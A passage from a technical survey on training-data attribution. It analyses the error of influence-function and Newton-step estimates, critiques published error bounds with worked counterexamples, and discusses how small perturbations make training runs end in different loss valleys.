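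For unregularised least squares with $d$ independent features, the leverages of all $n$ examples add up to $d$. The average leverage is therefore $d/n$, and the correction is small when there are many more examples than features. *TICDA* (2026), which attributes the predictions of models for tabular data to the examples in their context, derives a similar factor for ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large parameters. The average leverage in ridge regression is below $d/n$, so the first-order score is accurate for most examples in a typical table. The score becomes inaccurate when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the leverages then approach one. If an example's leverage $h$ equals one, the remaining examples no longer determine the parameters, and the formula no longer applies.

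A few examples can have errors far from the average. Two examples with the same first-order influence but leverages of 0.1 and 0.9 have true effects 1.1 and 10 times the estimate. The error can therefore change the ranking of examples as well as their scores.

### From regression diagnostics to rescaled influence

Statisticians worked this out in the 1970s while looking for individual observations that could distort a regression. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to the least-squares estimate. It combines the point's residual with the variances of the residuals and predictions, which depend on leverage. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, described tools for finding points with high leverage or influence. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and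 ANOVA*, studied the matrix that turns the observed targets into fitted ones. They note that this matrix, whose diagonal entries are the leverages, simplifies the calculation for removing a data point.

A 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg contains the result in a form close to modern data attribution. As Geertsema and Geertsema report it, when point $j$ is deleted, the size of the change in prediction $i$ is the matrix entry linking the two, times the residual of $j$, divided by one minus the leverage of $j$. The classical influence function gives the same expression without the division.

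Outside least squares, the Hessian changes as the parameters move, and no such formula is exact. The closest equivalent is a single *Newton step*: start from the trained parameters, take the Hessian of the remaining examples there, and jump to where the minimum would be if the loss were quadratic. Pregibon noticed in 1981 that this is remarkably accurate for logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use it to correct influence estimates. For logistic regression the correction is again $1/(1-h)$, with a leverage that depends on the predicted probability $\hat y$:

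$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. Computing $h_i$ takes one multiplication by $H^{-1}$, so the correction adds little to the work of the original estimate.

They test the rescaled estimate on images, emails and sounds, using logistic regressions trained on fixed features. They remove between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and retrain. The rescaled estimates mostly agree with retraining, while the ordinary ones are usually too small. The dataset sizes suggest that the correction matters more when there are fewer examples per feature. One dataset has 1,600 sound clips with 512 features each, so its average leverage could be as high as 0.32, which gives a correction factor of about 1.5. Another has 40,000 film reviews with 512 features, so its average leverage is at most 0.013 and the correction is barely noticeable. When they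 take smaller samples of the reviews, the ordinary estimate gets worse and the rescaled one degrades less. Strong regularisation lowers the leverages and brings the two estimates closer together.

These results help explain why influence functions in earlier experiments underestimated the effect of removing data but still ranked the removals well. If most examples have similar leverage, all the estimates are too small by about the same factor, so their order is still mostly correct. On a cat-versus-dog classification task, the leverages evidently varied too much for this to hold, since the ordinary estimate ranked the removed subsets incorrectly. The rescaled estimate also better predicted the effect of removing a deliberately mislabelled image.

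For a group of examples, the rescaled estimate adds up the separate corrections and ignores how the removals interact. If we remove both the 4 and one of the zeros, the true displacement is still −1, but the ordinary estimate is −0.5 and the rescaled one is −0.67. A later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), multiplies this rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ examples are removed. The method is meant for large datasets, and with only four numbers it overshoots to −1.33.

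The same paper compares the two errors in one convex case, logistic regression with normally distributed features and a number of examples $n$ far larger than the square of the dimension $d$. After removing one random example, the error of the Newton step is about $d/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the influence function is about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The Newton step accounts for the example's own Hessian and misses only the change in curvature as the parameters move, so in this setting leaving the removed example in the Hessian causes far more error than holding the curvature fixed. It would be risky to assume the same of a neural network, where curvature can vary much more and an example's own loss can curve downwards in some directions.

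The Newton step also connects these formulas to the training run. *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation* (Luo, Ren and Barber, 2023) shows how to estimate a model's performance on each training example if it had trained on all the others, without waiting for training to converge. Subtracting the recorded parameters from its update gives the recursion that Shi and colleagues published two years later. Luo and colleagues prove that this recursion converges to the Newton step under full-batch gradient descent and suitable conditions on the Hessian. The first-order estimate converges to the influence function under similar conditions, so the difference between the two trajectory methods becomes the classical difference between the Newton step and the influence function. Luo and colleagues leave open whether their convergence result holds for SGD.

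### One vector for every training example

The correction requires much more computation because it makes the propagation matrices depend on which example is missing, so a single backward pass can no longer score all the training examples. The backward pass can use a shared vector for an example only until it reaches that example's last occurrence in training. At earlier training steps, the example needs its own vector because its correction has changed the shared one.

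Shi and colleagues therefore carry a separate vector forward for each of the $n$ training examples. At every step, they multiply each vector separately by the batch Hessian, even if its example is not in the batch. Over $T$ updates, this takes about $nT$ Hessian-vector products, compared with $T$ for the first-order estimate. For the MNIST run described earlier, the count rises from 15,600 to 780 million. If the network had a million parameters, storing one vector per image at four bytes per number would take 200 gigabytes of memory.

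Retraining once without each of the $n$ examples takes about $nT$ batch gradients. The accumulative estimate takes about as many Hessian-vector products, each requiring computation of the same order as a gradient, so by this count it saves no computation over exact retraining. The same is true for only ten examples, since ten retrainings would take similar work and give the true displacements.

Any saving has to come from shared work. At a given step, all the vectors are multiplied by the Hessian of the same batch at the same parameters, whereas each retraining run has its own parameters. Luo and colleagues exploit this by computing the Hessian as an explicit matrix once per step and subtracting each example's contribution from it. With full batches, this is faster than retraining when there are many more examples than parameters. For a logistic regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 examples,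 they measured it as six to seven times faster than exact retraining. With mini-batches, the multiplications alone take about $np^2$ operations per step for $p$ parameters, against roughly $nMp$ for retraining, so the number of parameters has to be small compared with the batch size, which is far from true of neural networks.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the cost limits their method on very large datasets, and list five ways to reduce it:

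- **Processing the vectors together.** A PyTorch function called vmap combines the Hessian-vector products for a batch into one operation. This saves time on the hardware but does not reduce the number of products.
- **Using only some layers.** Restricting the calculation to, say, the final layer makes every vector much shorter. It also ignores any displacement in the rest of the network.
- **Saving fewer checkpoints.** Interpolating between saved parameters shrinks the log, at the price of replacing some recorded parameters with approximate ones.
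- **Correcting at random.** With probability one half the estimator applies the correction, and otherwise it falls back on the first-order rule.
- **Correcting only in influential stages.** The correction could apply during warm-up and the early epochs, with the first-order rule taking over afterwards.

The four-number case suggests how the last two would behave. If a coin toss decides at every update whether to apply the correction, the average multiplier is 0.5625 and the estimate tends on average to −0.857, which recovers a little under half of the missing 0.25. Tossing the coin at each occurrence may also save little, since an example that has received even one correction still needs its own vector. Deciding once per example would halve the number of vectors.

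Correcting only the early epochs saves more computation, because all the examples share the same matrices afterward and one backward pass can cover the rest of training. But the early corrections are worth making only if later updates preserve their effect. In the four-number case, every later update halves that effect, and the estimate gradually returns to −0.75.

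## How the error passes through later updates

Each update carries forward the existing error in an influence estimate and adds new error. The amount added depends on how far apart the recorded and counterfactual runs have moved.

### The error recursion

Write $\hat\Delta_t$ for the first-order estimate and $E_t=\Delta_t-\hat\Delta_t$ for its error. Subtracting the estimator's recursion from the exact one gives

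$$E_{t+1} = Z_tE_t + \eta_t\big(H_t(\theta_t)-\bar H_t\big)\Delta_t + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\big[g_*(\theta'_t)-g_*(\theta_t)\big]$$

The first term is the old error after one more update. The second comes from the curvature substitution, and the third from the gradient substitution. In their appendix, Hara and colleagues use the same recursion without the third term, because they analyse an example that occurs only once.

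Two constants limit the new error. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance $d$ changes any example's Hessian by at most $Ld$ (the *Lipschitz constant* of the Hessian is then $L$), and that no example's Hessian stretches a vector by more than a factor $\Lambda$. The points on the line from $\theta_t$ to $\theta'_t$ are on average half the displacement away from $\theta_t$, so $\bar H_t$ differs from $H_t(\theta_t)$ by at most $\tfrac12L\|\Delta_t\|$. The removed example's gradient changes by at most $\Lambda\|\Delta_t\|$. Therefore

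$$\|E_{t+1}\| \le \|Z_t\|\,\|E_t\| + \frac{\eta_tL}{2}\|\Delta_t\|^2 + a_t\frac{\eta_t\Lambda}{M}\|\Delta_t\|$$

where $\|Z_t\|$ is the largest factor by which $Z_t$ stretches any vector.

Both new terms depend on the displacement, not on the existing error, so an estimate that is perfect at one step can be wrong at the next because the two runs' parameters differ. In the four-number example, each update halves the old error and adds an eighth of the displacement. Once the displacement is close to 1, each update adds about 0.125, so the error settles at 0.25, where halving removes as much as the update adds.

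Each update multiplies the existing error in a given direction by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty updates reduce the error to about 1% of its size if $c=2$, leave it unchanged if $c=0$, and multiply it by 38 if $c=-2$, where the loss curves downwards.

### One removal followed by $m$ updates

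In the simplest case, an example is removed from a single update, $m$ more updates follow, and the learning rate $\eta$ is constant. Right after the removal, the estimate is exact and the displacement has length at most $\eta G/M$, where $G$ is an upper bound on the length of any gradient. The two bounds below are derived here from the recursion and do not come from a published theorem.

Suppose first that the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, and that $\eta\le1/\Lambda$. Every later update then multiplies both the displacement and the old error by at most $q=1-\eta\lambda$. After $k$ of these updates the displacement is at most $q^k\eta G/M$, so the next one adds an error of at most $\frac{\eta L}{2}(\eta G/M)^2q^{2k}$. The remaining $m-1-k$ updates shrink that contribution by at least $q^{m-1-k}$. Adding up all the contributions gives

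$$\|E\| \le \frac{\eta L}{2}\Big(\frac{\eta G}{M}\Big)^2q^{m-1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}q^k \;\le\; \frac{L}{2\lambda}\Big(\frac{\eta G}{M}\Big)^2(1-\eta\lambda)^{m-1}$$

Without convexity, an update can stretch the displacement and the error by up to $1+\eta\Lambda$. The same sum then gives

$$\|E\| \le \frac{L}{2\Lambda}\Big(\frac{\eta G}{M}\Big)^2(1+\eta\Lambda)^{2m}$$

Doubling the batch size halves the initial displacement and cuts both error bounds to a quarter. The exponent in the second bound is $2m$ because new error grows with the square of the displacement, which may grow by a factor of $1+\eta\Lambda$ at every update.

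A useful error bound should at least be smaller than the error of an estimator that always returns zero. That error is the displacement itself, which without convexity is at most $(\eta G/M)(1+\eta\Lambda)^m$. With the learning rate of 0.05 and batch size of 64 from the MNIST run of Hara and colleagues, and $G=L=\Lambda=1$ for illustration, the non-convex bound stays below this maximum for about 160 updates, or a fifth of an epoch. Real errors can be far smaller, since the bound assumes that every update stretches the displacement as much as possible.

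Deng and colleagues find that the error depends in practice on the learning rate and the number of updates left after the removal. They remove examples from single updates of small image classifiers trained with AdamW, a common alternative to SGD, and use an estimator adapted to it. The estimates rank the examples in a batch better when the learning rate is low or the end of training is near. They attribute this to the approximation errors from each update adding up. This accumulation matches the non-convex bound, but in a strongly convex problem a longer remaining run would eventually reduce the error. They also derive a formula that uses only the recorded run to indicate the size of each example's error. Its values have a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true sizes.

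### The original bounds

Hara and colleagues prove two bounds for an example that occurs once. Theorem 5 covers strongly convex losses. For an example removed at step $\tau$, define

$$h(a)=\frac{\eta_\tau}{M}\prod_{s=\tau+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_sa)\;\|g_*(\theta_\tau)\|$$

The theorem bounds the estimator's error by $\sqrt{2\big(h(\lambda)^2+h(\Lambda)^2\big)}$. But the lemma just before it bounds the true displacement by $h(\lambda)$, so an estimator that always returns zero has an error of at most $h(\lambda)$. The theorem's bound is at least $\sqrt2$ times as large.

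The theorem's error bound is loose in the two-epoch toy case. The first-order estimate is exact when the example 4 is left out of only the first update, but with $\lambda=\Lambda=1$ and $h=0.125$ the bound is 0.25, twice the total effect of leaving the example out of that update.

The weakness comes from the proof, which treats the true and estimated displacements as two vectors of limited length and makes almost no use of how they are related. The proof doesn't assume that the Hessian changes gradually, so the Hessians of the two runs may differ greatly even when their parameters are close. The last step also has a gap, because it requires the inner product of the two vectors to be at least $-h(\Lambda)^2$, which does not follow from limits on their lengths. The triangle inequality gives a safe bound of $2h(\lambda)$, which is looser still. The conference version by Hara and colleagues states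 the theorem in the same form.

Theorem 6 drops convexity and does assume a limit $L$ on how fast the Hessian changes. With a learning rate of about $\gamma/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, the bound is

$$\|E_T\| \le \frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\,\gamma^2TG^2L}{\Lambda}$$

This proof starts from the correct recursion, in which the displacement appears in the new error. It then replaces the displacement with $2\eta GT$, because neither run's parameters can move more than $\eta GT$ from the start. That limit would hold for any two runs with the same starting point, even with no training data in common. It does not use the fact that only one example in one batch is missing, so the batch size does not appear in the result. For one epoch of the MNIST run (781 updates), $2\eta GT$ is about 100,000 times the largest possible displacement right after the removal.

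The exponential is a bigger problem. In that same epoch $\gamma\sqrt T=\eta T\approx39$, so with $\Lambda=1$ the factor $e^{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T}$ is about $10^{17}$. For long enough training, the theorem's bound always exceeds $2\eta GT$, the limit that its own proof places on the displacement. (The proof also needs a limit on downward curvature, while the theorem only limits upward curvature.)

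The one advantage of the crude limit on the displacement is that it doesn't grow exponentially. With the illustrative constants above, Theorem 6 gives a smaller bound than the single-removal formula when more than about 630 of the epoch's 781 updates follow the removal, but neither bound is informative in that range.

Later work has not solved this. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, extend the first-order estimate to any chosen window of training and do allow for repeated occurrences. For a window that opens at the start of training, their bound after $t$ updates is essentially

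$$\frac1\Lambda\Big(\frac{LD^2}{2}+\varepsilon D\Big)\big(e^{\eta\Lambda(t+1)}-1\big)$$

where $D$ is the largest displacement in the window and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the batch Hessian changes when the example drops out. The term with $D^2$ comes from the curvature substitution, while the term with $\varepsilon$ plays the part of the gradient substitution. However, Xu and Wu assume that some $D$ exists and don't derive its size, so the theorem cannot show how small the error from one removal is. They describe the exponential as a worst case and report much smaller errors in experiments.

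*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) gives an error bound for a different estimator that grows as the cube of the number of updates rather than exponentially. But the bound includes a constant for the farthest that the parameters can move from their starting point when training on any subset of the data. Its main term also does not shrink as the training set grows, even though one example usually matters less in a larger set.

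### Does the error decay to zero?

Shi and colleagues give much more optimistic bounds, and they cover examples that recur in many batches. Their Theorem 4.1 is for strongly convex losses. After $n$ updates, counted from the example's first occurrence, the error of the first-order estimate is supposed to be at most

$$\frac{2G}{\lambda Mn}$$

and the error of their accumulative estimate at most

$$\frac{\eta G}{M}\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\Big)^{n-1}$$

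Both go to zero as training continues, the second much faster.

The four-number example refutes the first bound. It has $\lambda=\Lambda=1$, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.5, which satisfy the theorem's conditions. Both runs stay between 0 and 1, where no gradient is larger than 4. (The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit, so they can be bounded only over a limited range.) The bound after $n$ updates is therefore $2/n$, but the error rises towards 0.25. The error exceeds the bound from the ninth update on, and after 100 updates the error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.02.

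The mistake is in the appendix, where Shi and colleagues derive their error recursion. In the present notation it is $E_{t+1}=Z_tE_t+\eta_tR_t$, with

$$R_t=\frac1M\sum_{z\in B_t}\Big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)-H_t(\theta_t)\,E_t\Big]$$

The Hessian should multiply the displacement $\Delta_t$, because the gradients differ by approximately $H_t\Delta_t$. Instead it multiplies the estimation error $E_t$. The derivation also leaves out the push from the removed example in both the true and the estimated recursion, and with it the error from the gradient substitution. (The sign of $R_t$ is wrong too, but this has no effect on a bound on its size.)

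With $E_t$ in that position, the new error would be at most a multiple of $\|E_t\|$ plus a multiple of $\|E_t\|^2$. A small error would then produce only a small new error, and the contraction from strong convexity would drive the error to zero. In the correct recursion, new error comes from the displacement, which persists as long as the example keeps being dropped from batches.

Two further details confirm that there is a mistake in the proof. It reaches the same inequality for both estimates, yet concludes that one error shrinks like $1/n$ and the other geometrically. Also, immediately after the first removal, the true error of the accumulative estimate is zero, but the proof starts with an "error" of up to $\eta G/M$, which is the size of the displacement.

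The bound for the accumulative estimate is actually a valid bound on the displacement after a single removal. Both parts of Theorem 4.1 hold for an example that occurs once, but the two estimates are then identical.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not fit their theorem. They trained logistic regression for 40 epochs and compared the estimated changes in loss with the results of retraining. At learning rates of 0.1 and above the error fell over time, as they expected, but at 0.01 it rose. They attribute the rise to the small steps, which correct the accumulated bias slowly and let higher-order terms dominate. The correct recursion suggests a simpler explanation: the error starts at zero and grows as the runs separate, which takes longer at a low learning rate. Near a minimum the loss is almost flat, so the same parameter error produces a smaller error in the loss, and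 the falling errors therefore do not show that the parameter estimates were improving.

### The non-convex theorem

Theorem 4.2 of Shi and colleagues covers non-convex losses. With $N$ updates at a learning rate of $\gamma/\sqrt N$, their bounds are

$$\frac{G^2L\gamma^2N}{\Lambda}\,e^{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big[\frac{G^2L\gamma^3}{2\Lambda^2\sqrt N}+\frac{G\gamma^2}{M}\Big]e^{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt N}$$

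for the first-order and accumulative estimates respectively.

The first bound is also false for repeated examples. It is proportional to $L$, so it is zero for a quadratic loss, whose Hessian never changes, but the gradient substitution still causes an error. The theorem's assumptions allow convex losses, so the four-number example applies here too. With 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order estimate is off by 0.25.

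For the accumulative estimate, the proof again wrongly defines the error as the displacement, $\theta'_t-\theta_t$, and assumes that this never exceeds $\eta G/\Lambda$. Shi and colleagues call the assumption an induction hypothesis but never prove the induction step. In the run just described, the assumed limit is 0.4, but the displacement reaches 1. The final bound may still hold in many cases because the exponential is so large, but the proof doesn't establish it.

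They then divide the second bound by the first and conclude that the accumulative estimate is "asymptotically strictly better". The ratio of two upper bounds does not determine the ratio of the errors, because either error may be far below its bound. Part of the apparent advantage comes from an arithmetic mistake. The proof for the first-order estimate adds $N$ terms, each equal to $G^2L\gamma^2/(\Lambda N)$ before the exponential factor, so the sum should have no factor of $N$. Without the extra $N$, the ratio of the bounds approaches the constant $\Lambda/(GLM)$ instead of zero.

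### What the correction guarantees

The correct recursion does give the accumulative estimate a real advantage. Write $\tilde E_t$ for its error, $H_z$ for the Hessian of one example's loss, and $\bar H_{z,t}$ for the average of that Hessian between $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$. When the batch contains the removed example,

$$\tilde E_{t+1}=\Big(Z_t+\frac{\eta_t}{M}H_*(\theta_t)\Big)\tilde E_t+\frac{\eta_t}{M}\sum_{z\in B_t\setminus\{z^*\}}\big[H_z(\theta_t)-\bar H_{z,t}\big]\Delta_t$$

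The removed example's own remainder cancels, and the new error is at most $\frac{\eta_tL}{2}\|\Delta_t\|^2$. The term proportional to $\|\Delta_t\|$ has gone.

For a strongly convex loss with $\eta\le1/\Lambda$, suppose that the displacement never exceeds $D$. Summing the new errors, as before, gives these limits at every step, however often the example occurs:

$$\|E_t\|\le\frac{L}{2\lambda}D^2+\frac{\Lambda}{\lambda M}D,\qquad\|\tilde E_t\|\le\frac{L}{2\lambda}D^2$$

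These two bounds are also worked out here. In the four-number example, $L=0$ and $D=1$, so the bound is 0.25 for the first-order estimate and zero for the accumulative one. The first-order estimate's error settles at exactly 0.25.

The accumulative estimate thus has the better guarantee, but its error can still be larger. One illustration uses a single parameter that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and eight examples that are all in every batch. The removed example has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-11.5)^2$. The other seven all have the same loss, which is one of the two in the table. With either loss, the recorded run approaches 1 and the counterfactual run stays at 0, so the true displacement approaches −1.

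| Loss of the other seven examples | True displacement | First-order estimate | Accumulative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta^2-\theta^3/6$ | −1 | −1.31 | −1.50 |
| $\theta^2/2+\theta^3/6$ | −1 | −0.70 | −0.75 |

With the first loss, the curvature is lower at the recorded parameter than on average between the runs. The curvature substitution therefore makes the estimated displacement too large, while the gradient substitution makes it too small. These errors partly cancel in the first-order estimate, and correcting only the gradient removes that helpful cancellation. Both runs stay between 0 and 1, where this case satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4.1, so the accumulative estimate's error does not always decay to zero either. With the second loss, both substitutions make the estimate too small, and the correction brings it slightly closer to the true displacement.

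## When the two runs end in different places

In the cases so far, the loss had a single minimum, and removing a training example shifted it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and a small change early in training can change which one a run reaches. The recorded run may then contain almost no information about where the counterfactual run ends.

### Two valleys

The loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has one parameter, minima at −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0. Suppose the removed example appears only in the first update, which takes the parameter to 0.05. Without the example, the same update would take it to −0.05. Both runs then train on this loss with very small steps, which approximates *gradient flow*, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. Time $t$ is the sum of the learning rates since the first update. The recorded run follows

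$$\theta(t)=\frac{0.05\,e^t}{\sqrt D},\qquad D=1+0.0025\,(e^{2t}-1)$$

The counterfactual run is the mirror image of the recorded run, so the true displacement is $-2\theta(t)$. The first-order estimate, found by propagating the initial displacement of −0.1 along the recorded run, is $-0.1\,e^t/D^{3/2}$.

| Time $t$ | Recorded parameter | True displacement | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
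| 1 | 0.135 | −0.270 | −0.265 |
| 2 | 0.347 | −0.694 | −0.612 |
| 3 | 0.709 | −1.418 | −0.707 |
| 4 | 0.939 | −1.878 | −0.222 |
| 5 | 0.991 | −1.982 | −0.035 |

The curvature of the loss, $3\theta^2-1$, is negative near the ridge, so small displacements grow there. Once the recorded run passes $\theta=0.577$, the curvature is positive and small displacements shrink. The estimate is therefore largest in magnitude around $t=2.65$, at −0.77, and then decays towards zero, while the true displacement keeps growing towards −2. The ratio of the true displacement to the estimate is exactly $D$, which is 56 at $t=5$.

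The estimate is accurate for small displacements, because a run near 1 does return to 1 after one. But the counterfactual run is in the other valley, so the estimated influence is almost zero when the actual influence is largest.

Correcting the gradient substitution does not help, because the example occurs only once. Adding higher-order derivatives gives a Taylor series around the recorded run, which converges to the true displacement until about $t=2.45$. After that the series diverges, so adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

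Lowering the example's weight gradually from full to zero moves the starting point from 0.05 to −0.05. At $t=5$, the derivative of the final parameter with respect to this reduction in weight is −0.035 at both ends, but −14.8 halfway, where the run starts on the ridge. The true displacement is the average of this derivative over the whole path, and nearly all of it comes from a narrow band of weights around one half. The recorded run, at full weight, and the counterfactual run, at zero weight, both lie outside that band, so the derivative at either one misses most of the displacement.

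The estimate can also overstate the displacement. If the recorded run starts at 0.001 and the removal moves the start to −0.099, the initial displacement is again −0.1. At $t=5$ the estimate is −14.4, but the true displacement is −1.14. The recorded run is still close to the ridge, where small displacements keep growing, while the counterfactual run has already settled in its valley.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this "basin hop" and describes it as a global change that local gradients cannot predict. The classical influence function has the same limitation, because it follows a single minimum as it shifts. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to end at the shifted minimum.

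The rise and fall of the estimate also matters for anyone who tracks influence during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicts that influence can peak sharply or change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and reports such changes in language models. In the two-valley case, the estimate peaks when the recorded run stops amplifying small displacements, but the effect of removing the example has no peak there.

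### How fast two runs can separate

Schioppa and colleagues prove a general bound on the distance between two runs. One trains on the original loss and the other on a loss changed by an amount $\varepsilon$, with the same start and the same batches. The parameters must stay in a bounded region where the gradients of the two losses differ by at most $C\varepsilon$. The losses and their gradients must also have Lipschitz constants of at most $A$, which limits the curvature. Writing $S$ for the sum of the learning rates over $T$ updates, their bound is

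$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\le C\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

The proof starts by subtracting one run's updates from the other's. If $u_t$ is the distance between the runs after $t$ updates, then

$$u_t\le C\varepsilon\sum_{s<t}\eta_s+A\sum_{s<t}\eta_su_s$$

The first sum is the direct effect of changing the loss. The second arises because the runs compute their gradients at different parameters once they have separated. The unknown distance appears on both sides, and a discrete version of Gronwall's lemma, a standard tool for differential equations, removes it from the right-hand side. Each update can multiply the existing distance by at most $1+A\eta_s \le e^{A\eta_s}$, so the product of these factors has the summed learning rate in its exponent. Solving the recursion directly gives the tighter bound $C\varepsilon\,(e^{AS}-1)/A$, which is still exponential.

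Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the distance stops being proportional to $\varepsilon$ as $S$ grows, so that a first-order expansion no longer applies. But for any fixed $S$, the bound is still a constant times $\varepsilon$. That constant grows exponentially with $S$, so the bound guarantees a small distance only for smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$.

With the two-valley loss, the distance between the runs eventually stops being proportional to the initial change. If the recorded run stays exactly on the ridge and the other run starts a small distance $\delta$ away, the distance between them grows like $\delta e^t$ at first, then levels off at 1 whatever the value of $\delta$. Starting ten times closer to the ridge delays this by only about 2.3 units of time.

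An upper bound cannot show that real runs diverge this way. The constant $A$ also treats upward and downward curvature alike, although only downward curvature pushes runs apart under gradient flow. In the earlier four-number example, the bound grows exponentially with training while the true distance never exceeds 1.

Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between the two runs, starting from partly trained checkpoints of BERT (a language model) on a sentiment task and ResNet (an image classifier) on CIFAR10. They continued training each checkpoint with and without extra weight $\varepsilon$ on 16 training examples. The distance grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, first at a faster rate and then at a slower one. The fitted rate in the slower phase ranged from 30 to 130 depending on $\varepsilon$. If the distance were proportional to $\varepsilon$, the rate would be the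 same for every $\varepsilon$, so this variation is fairly direct evidence against proportionality.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues lowered the weight of single training examples and compared the resulting changes in loss with influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero, while for ResNet it was never high. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training. But they computed the scores only once, at the starting checkpoint. The first-order estimate of Hara and colleagues uses the parameters from the whole recorded run, so this test does not show how quickly that estimate fails.

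Deng and colleagues' results on the learning rate are more directly relevant, because their estimator does follow the training run. For a small MNIST network, the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. This fits the argument about the summed learning rate, but it does not distinguish changes of valley from ordinary curvature error.

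### A milder bound on a different quantity

Liu and Yang offer what they call a "less conservative" bound. They assume that the learning rate eventually stops rising and that, from some step $t_b$ onwards, $\eta_t\|H_t\|<1$. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight is then supposed to be at most its size at $t_b$ plus

$$\sum_{t\ge t_b}a_t\,\eta_t\,\|g_*(\theta_t)\|$$

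where $a_t$ is 1 when the batch contains the example, as before, and the average over the batch is absorbed into the loss. If the ratio of the example's gradient norms at successive occurrences tends to a limit below 1, the sum is finite. They infer that the derivative then converges, and that influence functions can work after all.

The condition on the Hessian is too weak. It prevents an update from stretching a displacement only if the loss has no downward curvature. A recorded run that sits on the ridge of the two-valley loss meets the condition with any small constant learning rate, yet the derivative there grows like $e^t$. The result holds if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues after $t_b$.

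The derivative can converge even if the gradient does not shrink to zero. In the four-number example, the gradient of the 4 moves only from −4 towards −3, so the sum in the bound is infinite, but the derivative settles at −0.75.

More importantly, Liu and Yang's theorem bounds the derivative along the recorded run, while Schioppa and colleagues' theorem bounds the distance between two runs. In the table above, the derivative goes to zero, but the runs still end 2 apart. A first-order estimate needs a finite derivative to exist, but a finite derivative does not show that the estimate predicts the effect of removal.

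Liu and Yang also compared estimates with the results of retraining for 100 MNIST images, using logistic regression, and found that the error grew roughly in line with the gradient norm. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so this experiment could not show what happens when retraining ends in a different valley.

### Tiny changes early and late in training

Several recent experiments test whether real networks behave like the two-valley example. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both to the end with identical batches and random numbers. They then measured the *loss barrier*, the most that the loss along the straight line between the two final networks rises above a linear interpolation of their losses. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks ended in the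 same valley.

For ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only when the perturbation was about 10% of the scale of the initial weights. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern. An early perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ led to a substantial barrier, and later ones had far less effect.

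Two networks can look different only because their units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to match the networks as closely as possible, but the barriers remained, and the internal representations also differed. They take this as evidence that the networks had learned different functions.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, unlike in the experiments of Schioppa and colleagues. The set-ups differed, since Schioppa and colleagues changed the loss at every step, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once. The curves of Kwok and colleagues were also nearly the same for all sizes of perturbation, so the final distance depended little on the size of the initial change. The two-valley loss behaves this way once the runs have separated, but a first-order estimate cannot, because it is proportional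 to the size of the initial change.

None of these perturbations removed a training example. The closest is Kwok and colleagues' "batch perturbation", which moves the weights along the gradient of one random batch. Near the start of training, the direction of the perturbation hardly mattered. Later, networks were more sensitive to batch perturbations than to random noise of the same size. Experiments with random noise may therefore understate the effect of removing data, which also moves the weights along a gradient.

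Training can also be sensitive to small changes after the first steps. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and perturbed its weights by $10^{-5}$ at various points. When they perturbed it at step 2,000 and trained for another 200 steps, the model's most likely next token changed in 35.7% of cases, although the validation loss was almost the same. A perturbation at step 4,000 had little effect. In two further runs, the most sensitive checkpoints they selected were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

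Two runs can reach the same loss but make different predictions, so an unchanged loss doesn't show that an attribution estimate is accurate. In the two-valley example, both runs reach a loss of zero with parameters of opposite sign. An estimator that predicts no change in average loss would be right, but it could be badly wrong about a test example whose prediction depends on the sign.

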